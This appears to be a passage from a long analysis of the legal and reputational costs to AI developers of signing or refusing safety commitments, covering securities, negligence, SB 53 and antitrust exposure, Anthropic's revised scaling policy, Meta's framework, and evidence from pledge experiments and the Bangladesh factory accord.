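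Anthropic's legal exposure grew when it sold shares to the public. A company is liable for an important false statement in the registration statement for a share offering even if the mistake was honest, and the legal protection for forecasts does not cover initial public offerings. According to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026), Anthropic raised $81.3 billion on 19 November 2026 by selling 980 million shares at $83 each. If a false safety statement in the filing caused the shares to fall 10% below that price, the buyers would lose about $8.1 billion. Each percentage point added to the chance of losing such a case would add about $81 million to Anthropic's expected loss.

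Little of the filing's reported discussion of liability concerns broken promises. Almazora reports that Anthropic told investors it could face claims for negligence, defective products, breaches of consumer protection law and failure to warn, because of harm from its models' output, from autonomous agents or from what customers do with them. These claims concern damage that could happen whether or not Anthropic had signed anything.

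Anthropic told investors that its position on safety could expose it to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). The warning is more about politicians and regulators than plaintiffs, and it concerns the company's views as a whole.

Anthropic also used its S-1 filing to limit what investors could claim it had promised. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the filing, concludes that Anthropic will accept evaluators embedded in the company but won't slow down further unless the rest of the industry does too. Otherwise, an investor who had read Amodei's essays could have claimed to expect a unilateral slowdown, or complained when one happened. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay,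 2026) reports that Anthropic also warned that its models could develop too fast for it to put adequate safety measures in place. After that warning, an investor would struggle to claim that Anthropic had guaranteed those measures.

Such warnings create a legal risk of their own. A commentary by The State of AI argues that a frank account of the danger gives plaintiffs' lawyers a document to quote, while a mild one could be contradicted by the company's own researchers, who have described the danger in public. A company has this problem because it and its staff talk about risk, whether or not it has signed a code.

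Exposure to securities law also doesn't explain which companies signed the EU code. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta all had public shareholders in July 2025, and only Meta refused to sign. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were all private, and the first two signed the code while xAI signed one chapter.

### Failing to take reasonable care

Someone harmed by an AI system can sue its developer for negligence. The claimant has to show that the developer owed a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable company would have, and so caused the harm. A signature helps the claimant show the lack of care. If a company has promised to test whether its models can help with cyberattacks, it can't easily argue later that such tests were impractical.

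American courts commonly compare the burden of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent, following a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Suppose a test costs $2 million and would cut the chance of a $1 billion accident by half a percentage point. Its expected benefit is $5 million, so skipping it would be negligent under this formula. The result is the same whether or not the developer signed a commitment. A signature only makes it easier to prove that the developer knew about the test and could afford it.

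A claimant can also use an industry code against a company that never signed it, as evidence of what other companies considered practical. A claimant could make that argument against Meta, which did not sign the EU code, because 21 companies signed all of it. Developers could still be liable if they all refused to sign. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand's court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports. Hardly any tugs carried radios at the time, but the court decided that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

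A company's own rules are often weaker evidence. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), a customer who had slipped on a puddle cited the store's safety manual as evidence. The Indiana Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the judge had told the jury that the manual showed what Wal-Mart considered ordinary care. The court reasoned that a company may set itself a higher standard than the law requires and should not be penalized for doing so. A developer could make the same argument about a code it had signed, though less convincingly if most of its competitors had signed too. A signed code would therefore probably be stronger evidence against a developer than a private policy.

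Even the small legal exposure that a signature adds matters, because the damages could be enormous. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might be able to cover a catastrophic incident. A developer that can't insure itself against the worst case has reason to give up a good deal to avoid even a small increase in its probability.

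It is unclear, though, how often reasonable care will be the issue, because, as Anthropic pointed out, courts have not settled whether an AI system is a product or a service. If it is a product, its maker can be liable for a defect without having been careless, and evidence of care, including a signed code, would matter less for either side. In any negligence case, the claimant must also prove that the omitted step would have prevented the harm, which will often be the hardest thing to prove when an unpredictable model caused it.

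### Breaking a published safety framework

California's SB 53 can penalize a developer for what it has written about itself. Since 1 January 2026, the state attorney general has been able to seek up to $1 million per violation if a large developer fails to publish a safety framework, departs from the one it published, fails to report a serious incident, or makes an important false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. The law protects statements that were made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. Private citizens can't sue for these penalties.

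Signing another text, such as the EU code, adds almost nothing to this exposure. In the framework, a developer must describe how it takes account of national and international standards and industry best practice. If it writes there that it will follow the EU code, California can penalise it for not doing so. But the developer chooses the wording, and it must publish a framework whether or not it has signed the code.

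The penalties are also small for companies of this size. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. Penalties for several violations could add up, and a finding by the attorney general would help other claimants, but the penalty alone would not deter a large developer from making a promise.

Developers can decide which of their documents carry this risk. Anthropic wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53. It keeps a separate Responsible Scaling Policy, which has described its approach to catastrophic risk since 2023 and which it calls "a voluntary framework". This lets the company be more ambitious in the voluntary policy without promising California that it will achieve everything in it. The separation isn't complete, because a false public statement about following the voluntary policy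 could still count as a false statement about managing catastrophic risk.

### The antitrust suit of September 2026

A company can violate antitrust law by keeping a promise, whereas consumer, securities and negligence law concern promises it breaks. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Proving that an agreement existed is often difficult, but a document signed by several competitors would prove that one did.

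On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. They claim that the companies agreed to slow AI development and that this made their subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States. Successful private plaintiffs in antitrust cases receive three times their damages, so the total award could be large even if each subscriber lost only a few dollars.

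The plaintiffs trace the start of the alleged coordination to the Pacing the Frontier statement in July, but they place most of the agreement on 12 September. Amodei published an essay that day calling for the industry to cooperate on slowing down, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported the idea. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the claim as one about "publicly agreeing".

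They concede that a company may slow down by itself for safety, and that companies may ask Congress or the White House for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They complain that the companies took a "shortcut" by agreeing among themselves. The July statement was a request to the government, so the concession weakens their use of it. US courts generally protect such requests from antitrust claims, even when competitors make them together.

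None of the four companies had commented when Huamani wrote the next day, and there are no reports of a formal answer or a ruling by early December. Their leaders' earlier statements suggest that they saw the legal risk differently. In the essay, Amodei had asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The plaintiffs can quote this as a sign that he knew there was a problem. Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it had to wait for an exemption.

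The defendants' best argument is probably that four executives who express similar opinions in public have not agreed on anything. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the US Supreme Court held that to start such a case, plaintiffs must allege facts that suggest an agreement, not just parallel behaviour. OpenAI's offer to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators is the most awkward fact for the defence, because one company was responding to another's specific undertaking, although letting in evaluators doesn't restrict what a company sells.

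The plaintiffs would also have to show that the agreement caused a slowdown. Almazora reports that Anthropic delayed training its next base model for more than a month because it was strengthening its protection against theft, and the plaintiffs accept that a company may pause alone. Another group of ChatGPT users sued Microsoft on a different antitrust theory, that it had harmed them by making OpenAI use only Microsoft's cloud computing. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that a federal judge in California dismissed the antitrust claim, though Microsoft failed to move the dispute into private arbitration.

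If the plaintiffs can prove an agreement to slow development, safety may be a poor defence. An engineers' society banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap work would endanger the public. The US Supreme Court rejected that argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), because Congress had decided in favour of competition and the engineers could not make their own exception. A joint rule on how to test models is much safer legally than a joint limit on how fast to build them, because courts weigh the benefits of technical standards against their effect on competition.

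Government encouragement doesn't remove the risk either. In July 2019 Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with California to meet stricter emissions standards than the federal government planned to require. The Justice Department opened an antitrust investigation and closed it in February 2020 without taking action, but only the four carmakers that joined the deal had to answer its questions. On 3 September, Bores and other legislators similarly asked AI developers for a joint pacing framework. Their letter gives no antitrust immunity, because a state can authorise restraints on competition only through a clear policy that it also supervises. Two weeks after the letter, the subscribers sued over something much less formal than a joint framework.

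Withholding a signature gave the defendants little protection. The plaintiffs sued OpenAI and xAI, although neither Altman nor any senior figure from xAI was among the leading signatories of the July statement. Meta's chief scientist had signed, but the plaintiffs did not sue Meta, probably because Zuckerberg openly opposed a slowdown.

Eleven days after the suit began, all four defendants still signed a joint commitment, the White House accord, alongside two of their competitors. The accord doesn't limit the pace of development, so it carries far less antitrust risk than a promise to slow down. That risk would be a good legal reason to decline an agreement on pacing, but not to decline the EU code, which each company follows separately and which doesn't limit output.

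### How much a company avoids by not signing

A developer that refuses to sign still publishes policies, talks to the press and reports to governments. The legal risk of signing therefore depends on how much a signature adds to the evidence a claimant would have anyway.

| Legal route | What a claimant can use without a signature | What signing adds |
|---|---|---|
| US consumer law | The company's own policies and announcements | Little, unless the company already has an FTC order against it |
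| EU consumer law | False claims in the company's own marketing | Liability for breaking the code itself, if the company advertises that it follows it |
| Securities law | Share filings, safety reports and interviews | Little |
| Negligence | The same code, as evidence of industry practice | Some evidence that the company thought a precaution practical |
| SB 53 | The framework that the law requires | Almost nothing |
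| Antitrust law | Public statements and contacts between rivals | Proof of an agreement, which matters if the text limits pace or output |

Commitments also repeat one another. Anthropic, which has signed many of them, reports "considerable overlap in their core requirements". A company that has promised five times to test its models for dangerous abilities adds very little legal exposure by promising a sixth time.

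A company that overlooks its own publications will overestimate the legal cost of signing. The illustrative developer described earlier declined because signing added two percentage points to its chance of losing a case worth 1,000. Suppose its lawyers had compared signing with saying nothing at all, and its published policy already accounted for one and a half of those points. Signing would then add only half a point, so the expected cost of litigation would fall from 20 to 5, and total costs would fall from 45 to 30. With gains of 40, the developer should sign.

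Refusing to sign does have one advantage, which is that a developer can rewrite its own policy before breaking it, whereas no signatory can revise the EU code by itself. Anthropic published versions 3.2, 3.3 and 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy between 29 April and 8 July 2026. An earlier change went further. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, calls it the policy's most significant update and explains that the older policy had included a commitment to pause under certain conditions.

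California's SB 53 has reduced the legal advantage of not signing. A large developer can still change its framework, but it has to publish any important change within 30 days and give its reasons. No such law was in force in California in July 2025, when Meta and xAI made their decisions about the EU code, so not signing avoided more legal risk then than it does now.

Even a developer's own policy can raise antitrust questions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix headed "Commitments Related to Competitors". A company that says publicly what it will do if its rivals do the same has made something close to an offer, and a plaintiff could argue that a rival accepted it even if neither company signed anything.

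Helping to draft a text creates legal exposure that refusing to sign doesn't remove. In a US civil case, each side can demand the other's relevant documents unless a legal privilege protects them. Privilege covers a company's confidential discussions with its lawyers about legal advice, but not the comments it submitted on a draft code. The Chatham House rule, which governed the EU and British meetings, doesn't bind a court. If a developer wrote that a proposed test would work but cost too much, then declined the code and skipped the test, a claimant could use that comment to show that the developer knew of the precaution and rejected it. This may be more damaging than a signature. A comment that the test gave unreliable results would help the developer instead.

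A company that mainly feared litigation would therefore be careful about drafting as well as signing. It would stay out of the working groups or leave written comments to a trade association. Meta instead sent objections under its own name and lobbied for changes even after it had refused to sign, which suggests that it wanted to change what the text required.

### When a signature lowers the risk

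Signing can also help a company defend itself in court. A developer accused of negligence can show that it followed a standard drawn up by independent experts and accepted by most of its industry. American courts treat this as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive proof, as the T.J. Hooper tugboat case established. The same evidence can also help against a claim for punitive damages, which usually requires proof that the company was reckless or worse.

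The White House accord could help directors in a similar way. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, shareholders can sue directors who make no serious effort to oversee a risk central to the business. Boeing's shareholders brought such a case after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. In 2021 a judge let the case go ahead, noting that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, and it later settled for $237.5 million. The accord requires a developer to set up a board committee that reads safety audits, which would answer that criticism. But the committee's papers would also show what the directors knew, so the committee protects them only if they act on what they read.

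The legal benefit of signing depends on whether the company keeps its promise. Suppose a developer that hasn't signed has a 10% chance of losing a negligence case after an accident. If it signs and complies, the chance falls to 7%, and if it signs and fails to comply, the chance rises to 18%. Signing therefore lowers its overall risk if its chance of failing to comply is below 3/11, or about 27%. These numbers are invented, but there is a similar threshold whenever complying lowers the risk and failing to comply raises it.

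A developer that expects a signature to bring it more lawsuits must think it has a fair chance of breaking the commitment, or be unable to tell whether it will. Vague terms such as "state-of-the-art" make compliance hard to predict, and a cautious lawyer will assume a demanding interpretation. Meta's choices are consistent with this. Its engineers could work out in advance whether they could meet the watermarking requirements of the code it signed in 2026. Compliance with the safety chapter it refused depends much more on what officials consider adequate.

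## What companies did after signing or declining

A company that expects to break a commitment has reason not to sign it only if breaking it would have consequences. If signatories mostly carry on as before and nobody penalizes them for lapses, fear of being bound explains few refusals. Outsiders have looked closely at two sets of promises: the 2023 White House commitments and the safety frameworks that developers agreed at Seoul in 2024 to publish.

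### How the White House signatories scored

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies that made the 2023 commitments. It divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators taken from their text, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models. A company got 1 for an indicator if its own public documents showed that it had done what it had committed to do, and 0 otherwise. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, about 76%, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. The scoring excluded leaks, press reports and anything published after 31 December 2024.

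The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple came last with 13.3%, or four. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, while the eight that joined that September averaged 44.6%.

Companies did worst of all eight commitments on securing model weights. In their summary, Wang and colleagues give an average of 17%, with 11 of the 16 companies at zero. The average in their detailed results is 22.9%, because Palantir has full marks there but zero in the summary. Both averages are lower than those for the other seven commitments.

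The low scores for protecting model weights, including the zeros, probably reflect a lack of disclosure more than a lack of security. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish what they did, and a detailed account of security measures could help a thief. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to protect their weights.

Some high scores also mean little. Companies averaged 92.2% on watermarking and similar marks of origin, partly because those that make no audio or images got the points automatically. Every company reported what its models can do, which it would want to tell customers anyway. By contrast, only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, and no company showed that it supported efforts to help citizens understand AI. On the whole, the signatories scored highest on commitments that matched their commercial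 interests.

The White House created no way to monitor any of this, and no signatory is known to have lost anything over a low score.

### Whether signing changed anything

These scores can't show how much signing changed the companies' conduct. All 16 companies signed, so the study has no non-signatories to compare them with, and it didn't score their conduct before July 2023.

Suppose signatories rose from 40% to 53% after signing, while similar companies that had not signed rose from 38% to 49% over the same period because customers were asking every developer for more information. Signing would then account for only 2 points of the signatories' 13-point gain. Wang and colleagues have only the 53% figure. They recommend that future signatories report what they did about each commitment, partly so that outsiders can tell whether the companies changed anything.

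The higher scores of early signatories don't show that signing changed what companies did. Both early and later signatories had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first seven companies' practices already fitted the commitments better. Inflection's score supports this explanation. It signed with the other six in July 2023 but scored 36.7%, below the average of the September group. The other six all scored at least 66.7%, and all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. Being a leading developer seems to have mattered more than signing early. However, Inflection is an imperfect test because Microsoft hired most of its staff in March 2024.

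### Weakened promises to pause

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) covers companies that declined commitments as well as those that signed. Seven outside experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to governance. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged the grades. The institute gathered evidence up to 3 June from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered, but it could not check what companies said about themselves.

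Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta got a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company got higher than a D+ for its plans to control AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

The institute is not a neutral judge. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its worries. Its grades also slightly favour companies that sign things, because the indicators reward signing the EU code and the Seoul commitments, endorsing the institute's own Superintelligence Statement and answering its survey.

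The reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own if their models came close to danger thresholds. Since April 2025, for example, OpenAI's framework has let the company adjust its safeguards in light of the risks that other developers' systems already pose. If OpenAI does this, it must say so publicly, keep the overall risk of severe harm from rising, and stay more protective than those developers.

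Three of these four companies signed the whole EU code and Meta refused, so signing it did not distinguish companies that kept their promises from those that loosened them. All four had also signed the Seoul commitments, which let signatories change their approach if they explain why. Loosening a framework therefore doesn't necessarily break those commitments.

### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Anthropic's change attracted the most criticism because its original promise was unusually strong. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle, whatever its rivals did. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, replaced that pledge with a promise to consider pausing, depending partly on what competitors are doing.

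Anthropic's stated reason was that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe. This is the free-riding problem for a company that had promised to act alone. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too. It had presumably expected other developers or governments to follow its example, and by 2026 it no longer did.

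The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It recommends that every developer make a strong case that neither its products nor stolen weights will make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic commits itself to less, such as keeping or improving its existing protections against help with known chemical and biological weapons. Many of its other plans are now public goals instead of firm commitments.

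Anthropic also took on new duties:

- It publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.
- About once a year, it pays an outside party to review whether it followed the policy's main procedures.
- Outside reviewers must examine a risk report if it covers highly capable models and Anthropic has removed information that a safety researcher would consider important.
- If a comparison with rivals' risks plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and a separate body of trustees must approve it, as well as the chief executive.

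Anthropic replaced a promise about what it would do with several about what it would disclose and who would review it. Outsiders can check the new promises more easily, but none requires the company to stop.

One of the institute's reviewers wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the institute recommended that Anthropic reverse it. But Anthropic kept its C+, its first place overall and the highest grade for its safety framework. Investors still bought its shares when it went public that November. Chatbot subscribers sued it in September over its agreement to slow down, not over its withdrawn promise to pause.

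Anthropic dropped the pledge but later delayed training its next base model for security reasons. In mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the option of a pause, provided that well-resourced developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms that outsiders could verify.

### The cost of taking back a promise

So far, the precedent set by a commitment has made it easier for others to demand more. A commitment could also make it harder for the company to do less later, and the criticism of Anthropic suggests that this happens to some extent. The institute told Anthropic and Google to reverse their retreats on pausing, but made no such demand of xAI, whose framework has no procedure linking danger thresholds to release decisions. Critics could cite Anthropic's and Google's own earlier commitments, but had only a general standard for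 judging xAI.

Wang and colleagues scored the 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments on the promises they had made. They left out xAI and Mistral because neither had signed.

So far, developers seem to suffer little for withdrawing a promise. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that it will want to withdraw one. If it rates the resulting embarrassment at 10, the promise adds 3 to the expected embarrassment from signing, and if it rates the embarrassment at 2, the promise adds only 0.6. What followed Anthropic's retreat looks closer to the second case. Among the other companies that weakened their pledges, OpenAI fell from C+ to C, Google stayed at C and Meta rose from D to D+, and nothing suggests that pausing decided any of these grades. The damage to Anthropic's standing with customers or its own staff is harder to see and could be larger.

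One company's retreat can also make it easier for others to retreat. OpenAI had made its safeguards depend partly on what other developers did ten months before Anthropic changed its policy. If several developers allow themselves to do less when their rivals do less, the first to weaken its safeguards gives the others an excuse to follow.

This evidence comes from promises that companies wrote for themselves and could change alone, unlike the EU code. The mild consequences of Anthropic's retreat therefore weaken the precedent explanation more for texts like the Seoul commitments than for the EU code. Meta also could not have known in July 2025 how mild those consequences would be in 2026.

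### Meta's own safety framework

Meta updated its Frontier AI Framework on 14 July 2025, four days before it refused to sign the EU code. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published that December, called the framework relatively comprehensive, but said that it set the trigger for safeguards too high and left unclear who made decisions.

Meta issued a new version, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, on 7 April 2026. It gives Meta's Chief AI Officer the power to approve or hold back each model, which largely answers the complaint about decisions. The framework covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control over AI, and rates each risk as moderate or lower, high, or critical. A risk is high if releasing the model could contribute substantially to a catastrophe, and it can be critical if continued development could do so even without a release.

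Meta also promises to publish a report with each major release. In its report on the model Muse Spark, Meta says it tested a version that it had trained not to refuse requests, and could not rule out that the model would substantially help someone cause a chemical or biological catastrophe. It therefore rated the risk as high. After adding safeguards, it judged the remaining risk moderate or lower, which its framework accepts for release.

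The table compares Meta with five companies that signed the EU code's safety chapter. It shows what each had made public by June 2026.

| Company | EU safety chapter | Public safety framework | Dangers covered in tests of its main model | Outside audit in the framework | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Yes | Biological and chemical, cyber, AI research, misalignment, manipulation | Yearly review of procedures | C+ |
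| OpenAI | Signed | Yes | Biological and chemical, cyber, AI research, misalignment | Security controls only | C |
| Google DeepMind | Signed | Yes | Biological and chemical, cyber, AI research, misalignment, manipulation | None | C |
| Meta | Refused | Yes | Biological and chemical, cyber, AI research, misalignment | None | D+ |
| xAI | Signed | Yes | Biological and chemical, cyber, deception | None | F |
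| Mistral | Signed | No | None | No framework | F |

Meta's published practices are closer to those of OpenAI and Google than to those of xAI or Mistral. Meta's report omits tests of whether the model can manipulate people, a risk the AI Act covers, but so does OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5. Google's framework, like Meta's, provides for no audit, and unlike Meta's, it doesn't specify who makes the final decision on a release.

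Meta still trails the three leaders. The reviewers gave it a D+ for risk assessment and gave each of the leaders a C+. Its framework doesn't specify performance thresholds for chemical and biological risks or whether the board can block a release.

Mistral's record is the strongest evidence against treating a signature as a sign of good conduct. It signed the whole EU code and the Seoul commitments, but had no public safety framework nearly sixteen months after the deadline it had agreed to at Seoul. Z.ai, which signed the Seoul commitments as Zhipu.ai, had not published one either. Neither company is known to have faced any consequence beyond bad grades.

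Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models, whose users can add the safety controls they need. That may explain some of Mistral's low marks, but not its lack of a published framework, since Meta published one while releasing open models. The EU code mainly covers what signatories show the regulator, so Mistral may have given the AI Office a framework that the public hasn't seen. xAI may also have given the office more than its public framework, which doesn't say who decides whether to release a model.

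Outside testing is harder to compare. The reviewers credited Meta with more external evaluation and praised OpenAI for the range of its outside testers, but they found almost no company whose safety tests had a genuinely independent review. Google and OpenAI pay some of their outside testers. OpenAI disclosed that outsiders finished their tests only after its own staff had been using the model widely for some time. As of June 2026, there was no visible sign that signing the EU code had made outside testing more independent.

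### Why Meta and the signatories look alike

Between the two editions of the index, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI, which had signed the safety chapter, fell from fourth to seventh. Two companies are too few to show that signing makes no difference. The reviewers also noticed that Meta's attitude to the risks of advanced AI changed after new leaders took over, which has nothing to do with the code.

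The law is a more general explanation, because the AI Act and California's SB 53 apply to Meta whether or not it signs. The Future of Life Institute observed that five developers, including Meta, had published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. Meta's framework shares wording with the California law: both protect staff who report a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from catastrophic risk. Promising to have a framework adds little for a developer that must publish one anyway, so companies that sign and companies that refuse produce similar documents.

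Binding law doesn't guarantee more openness in every respect. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, found that developers became less transparent about their models in 2025, the year most leading developers signed the EU code, after improving the year before. This may be partly because much of the documentation the code requires goes to regulators and not to the public.

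The main difference between Meta and the signatories seems to be who may check their work. Meta writes its own thresholds, decides whether it has met them and chooses what to leave out of its reports. A signatory also writes its own thresholds but has agreed to let the AI Office and independent evaluators check its work. The available evidence suggests that Meta refused to sign much more because it was unwilling to accept this supervision than because it tests models differently. This conclusion is based only on what companies have published, so signatories may be doing more in private.

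This record is also weaker evidence that companies fear being bound than it first appears. Companies broke or loosened promises with few consequences when nobody could enforce them, and Meta signed those promises too. It refused the EU code, the one text backed by a regulator. Meta could reasonably have expected worse consequences for breaking the code than for ignoring a White House pledge, though no one has yet shown that they are worse. Refusing protects Meta only in part, because the AI Office can now investigate it under the Act anyway.

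## Experiments on pledges, and refusals in other fields

Meta is the only AI developer known to have helped draft a code and then openly refused to sign it, and a single case can't show how common its reasons are. Economists have tested promises in laboratory experiments, where they can change one feature at a time. Clothing companies and governments have also declined agreements they helped write, in some cases long enough ago to see what happened afterward.

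### Promises without penalties

Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg ran two experiments on promises that nobody could enforce. They had climate change in mind but did not tell the players.

The first experiment, reported in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012), put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany into groups of ten. Each player could contribute up to ten chips costing €0.10 each and up to ten more costing €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before contributing, players proposed a group total and pledged individual contributions, neither of which was binding.

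Ten groups played by these rules. Ten more knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, ten knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200 chips, and ten faced both uncertainties.

| What was uncertain | Average pledge per player | Average group contribution | Players who gave at least what they pledged | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.7 | 150.9 | 98% | 8 of 10 |
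| Size of the loss | 14.4 | 155.5 | 98% | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold | 15.8 | 77.2 | 18% | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 15.5 | 79.9 | 25% | 0 of 10 |

Players pledged about the same amount throughout, but they kept their pledges only when they knew the threshold. The payoffs explain why. If the threshold is 150 and the other nine players contribute 15 chips each, the tenth player's 15 chips cost €6 and bring the group exactly to 150. Withholding them saves €5.25, after subtracting the lost €0.05 per chip, but missing the threshold costs that player €15.

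If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip above 100 reduces the chance of the loss by one percentage point. The player gains €0.15 from that reduction and €0.05 from the payment. Nobody acting alone would pay €1 for a benefit of €0.20, even though the chip is worth €2 to the group.

A promise without a penalty can therefore hold if breaking it would hurt the player who breaks it. Developers who promise restraint are probably closer to the players with an uncertain threshold, because nobody knows at what level of capability a model could cause a catastrophe. A precise number in a text, such as the AI Act's 10^25 operations, makes clear who has to comply but not where the danger starts. Still, *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that groups facing an uncertain threshold cooperate more than groups facing no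 threshold.

The second experiment tested whether criticism from other players could replace a penalty. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, put 195 students into groups of five. Each player had five chips worth €0.10 each and fifteen worth €1 each. If a group contributed 50 chips or fewer, each member was certain to lose €20. Above 50 chips, the chance of the loss fell steadily, reaching zero at 100. Players set a group target, made individual pledges and contributed in two rounds.

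Players in 29 groups graded one another from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient), either after the pledges, between the two rounds, or at the end. The grades did not affect anyone's money. Players in the other ten groups did not grade one another.

In all four versions, average pledges fell short of the target and average contributions fell short of the pledges. Groups that graded at the end gave 19% more than those without grades, which cut the average risk of the loss from 84% to 62%. With so few groups, that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.11). Earlier grading had no clear effect on contributions.

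Grading had a clearer effect on what players said they would do. Players who expected grades after the pledges or at the end proposed group targets about 13 chips higher. Public scorecards for AI developers might likewise produce more ambitious promises without much change in conduct.

When players graded at the end, those who had pledged more got worse grades than those who had contributed the same amount but pledged less. Anthropic had a similar experience when it withdrew its promise to pause. A developer that expects this kind of review has reason to promise less, or nothing.

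Neither experiment let players promise to contribute only if others did, but players behaved somewhat as if they had made such a promise. For each extra chip they expected the others to give on average, they gave about 0.77 more. Only one player in the eleven most successful groups gave five chips or fewer in the first round. The six least successful groups had 1.66 such players on average, and others responded by giving less in the second round. This suggests that a promise that takes effect only once others join could help by reassuring people who are willing to cooperate but don't want to do so alone.

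The players were students, who are a weak stand-in for companies with lawyers, and the most any of them could take home from the second experiment was €38.50. They had to make a pledge, so the experiments can't show who would have refused. Nobody could sue them for breaking it, and no government could use it to demand more of them later, so the experiments don't test the effects of legal risk or precedent.

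The players also knew one another only by a letter of the alphabet and played the real game once, whereas developers deal with the same governments and rivals for years. A company therefore has more reason than a student to keep a promise, though its lawyers also make it more reluctant to promise anything. The experiments are most useful for understanding free-riding among a few competitors, and their groups of five are about the right size for that.

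### The factory-safety accord that Gap helped to write

On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. A month later, more than 40 clothing companies signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with trade unions, but Gap and Walmart declined. The signatories agreed to make their suppliers accept independent inspections and repair hazards, and to pay prices high enough for the factories to afford the repairs.

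The Bangladesh Fire and Safety Accord was based closely on an earlier memorandum that Gap helped write, so Gap counts as a drafter by the standard used here for AI developers. Clean Clothes Campaign and Maquila Solidarity Network's *The History behind the Bangladesh Fire and Safety Accord* (2013) recounts that Gap negotiated with unions and campaigners through much of 2011 and contributed to the memorandum's final wording, then would not sign it. Both groups took part in those talks and were pressing companies to join, so they are not neutral. But Inter Press Service's *U.S. Retailers Holding Out on Bangladesh Safety Agreement* (2013) also reported that Gap had come close to signing in 2012.

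Walmart played a smaller part. It attended the early talks, but at a 2011 meeting it declined to pay more for safer factories because of the expense, according to *Walmart in 2011* (Gastaldo, 2012). In December 2012 it joined three European retailers in proposing a looser programme. There is no good evidence that Walmart wrote any of the text it refused.

PVH, the American owner of Calvin Klein, and the German retailer Tchibo did sign the earlier agreement in 2012. It was to take effect only once four major buyers had signed, so the first signatories would not have to act alone. But no other company joined before the Rana Plaza collapse, even after a fire at another factory killed at least 112 people that November. A conditional promise may reassure companies that already want to sign, but it does little to persuade the others.

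The main disagreement in May 2013 was over Article 5 of the Accord. *The Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (Levine and Ambast, 2020) explains that a committee of companies and unions would first decide any dispute between signatories. Either side could then appeal to binding arbitration, and a court in the losing company's home country could enforce the result.

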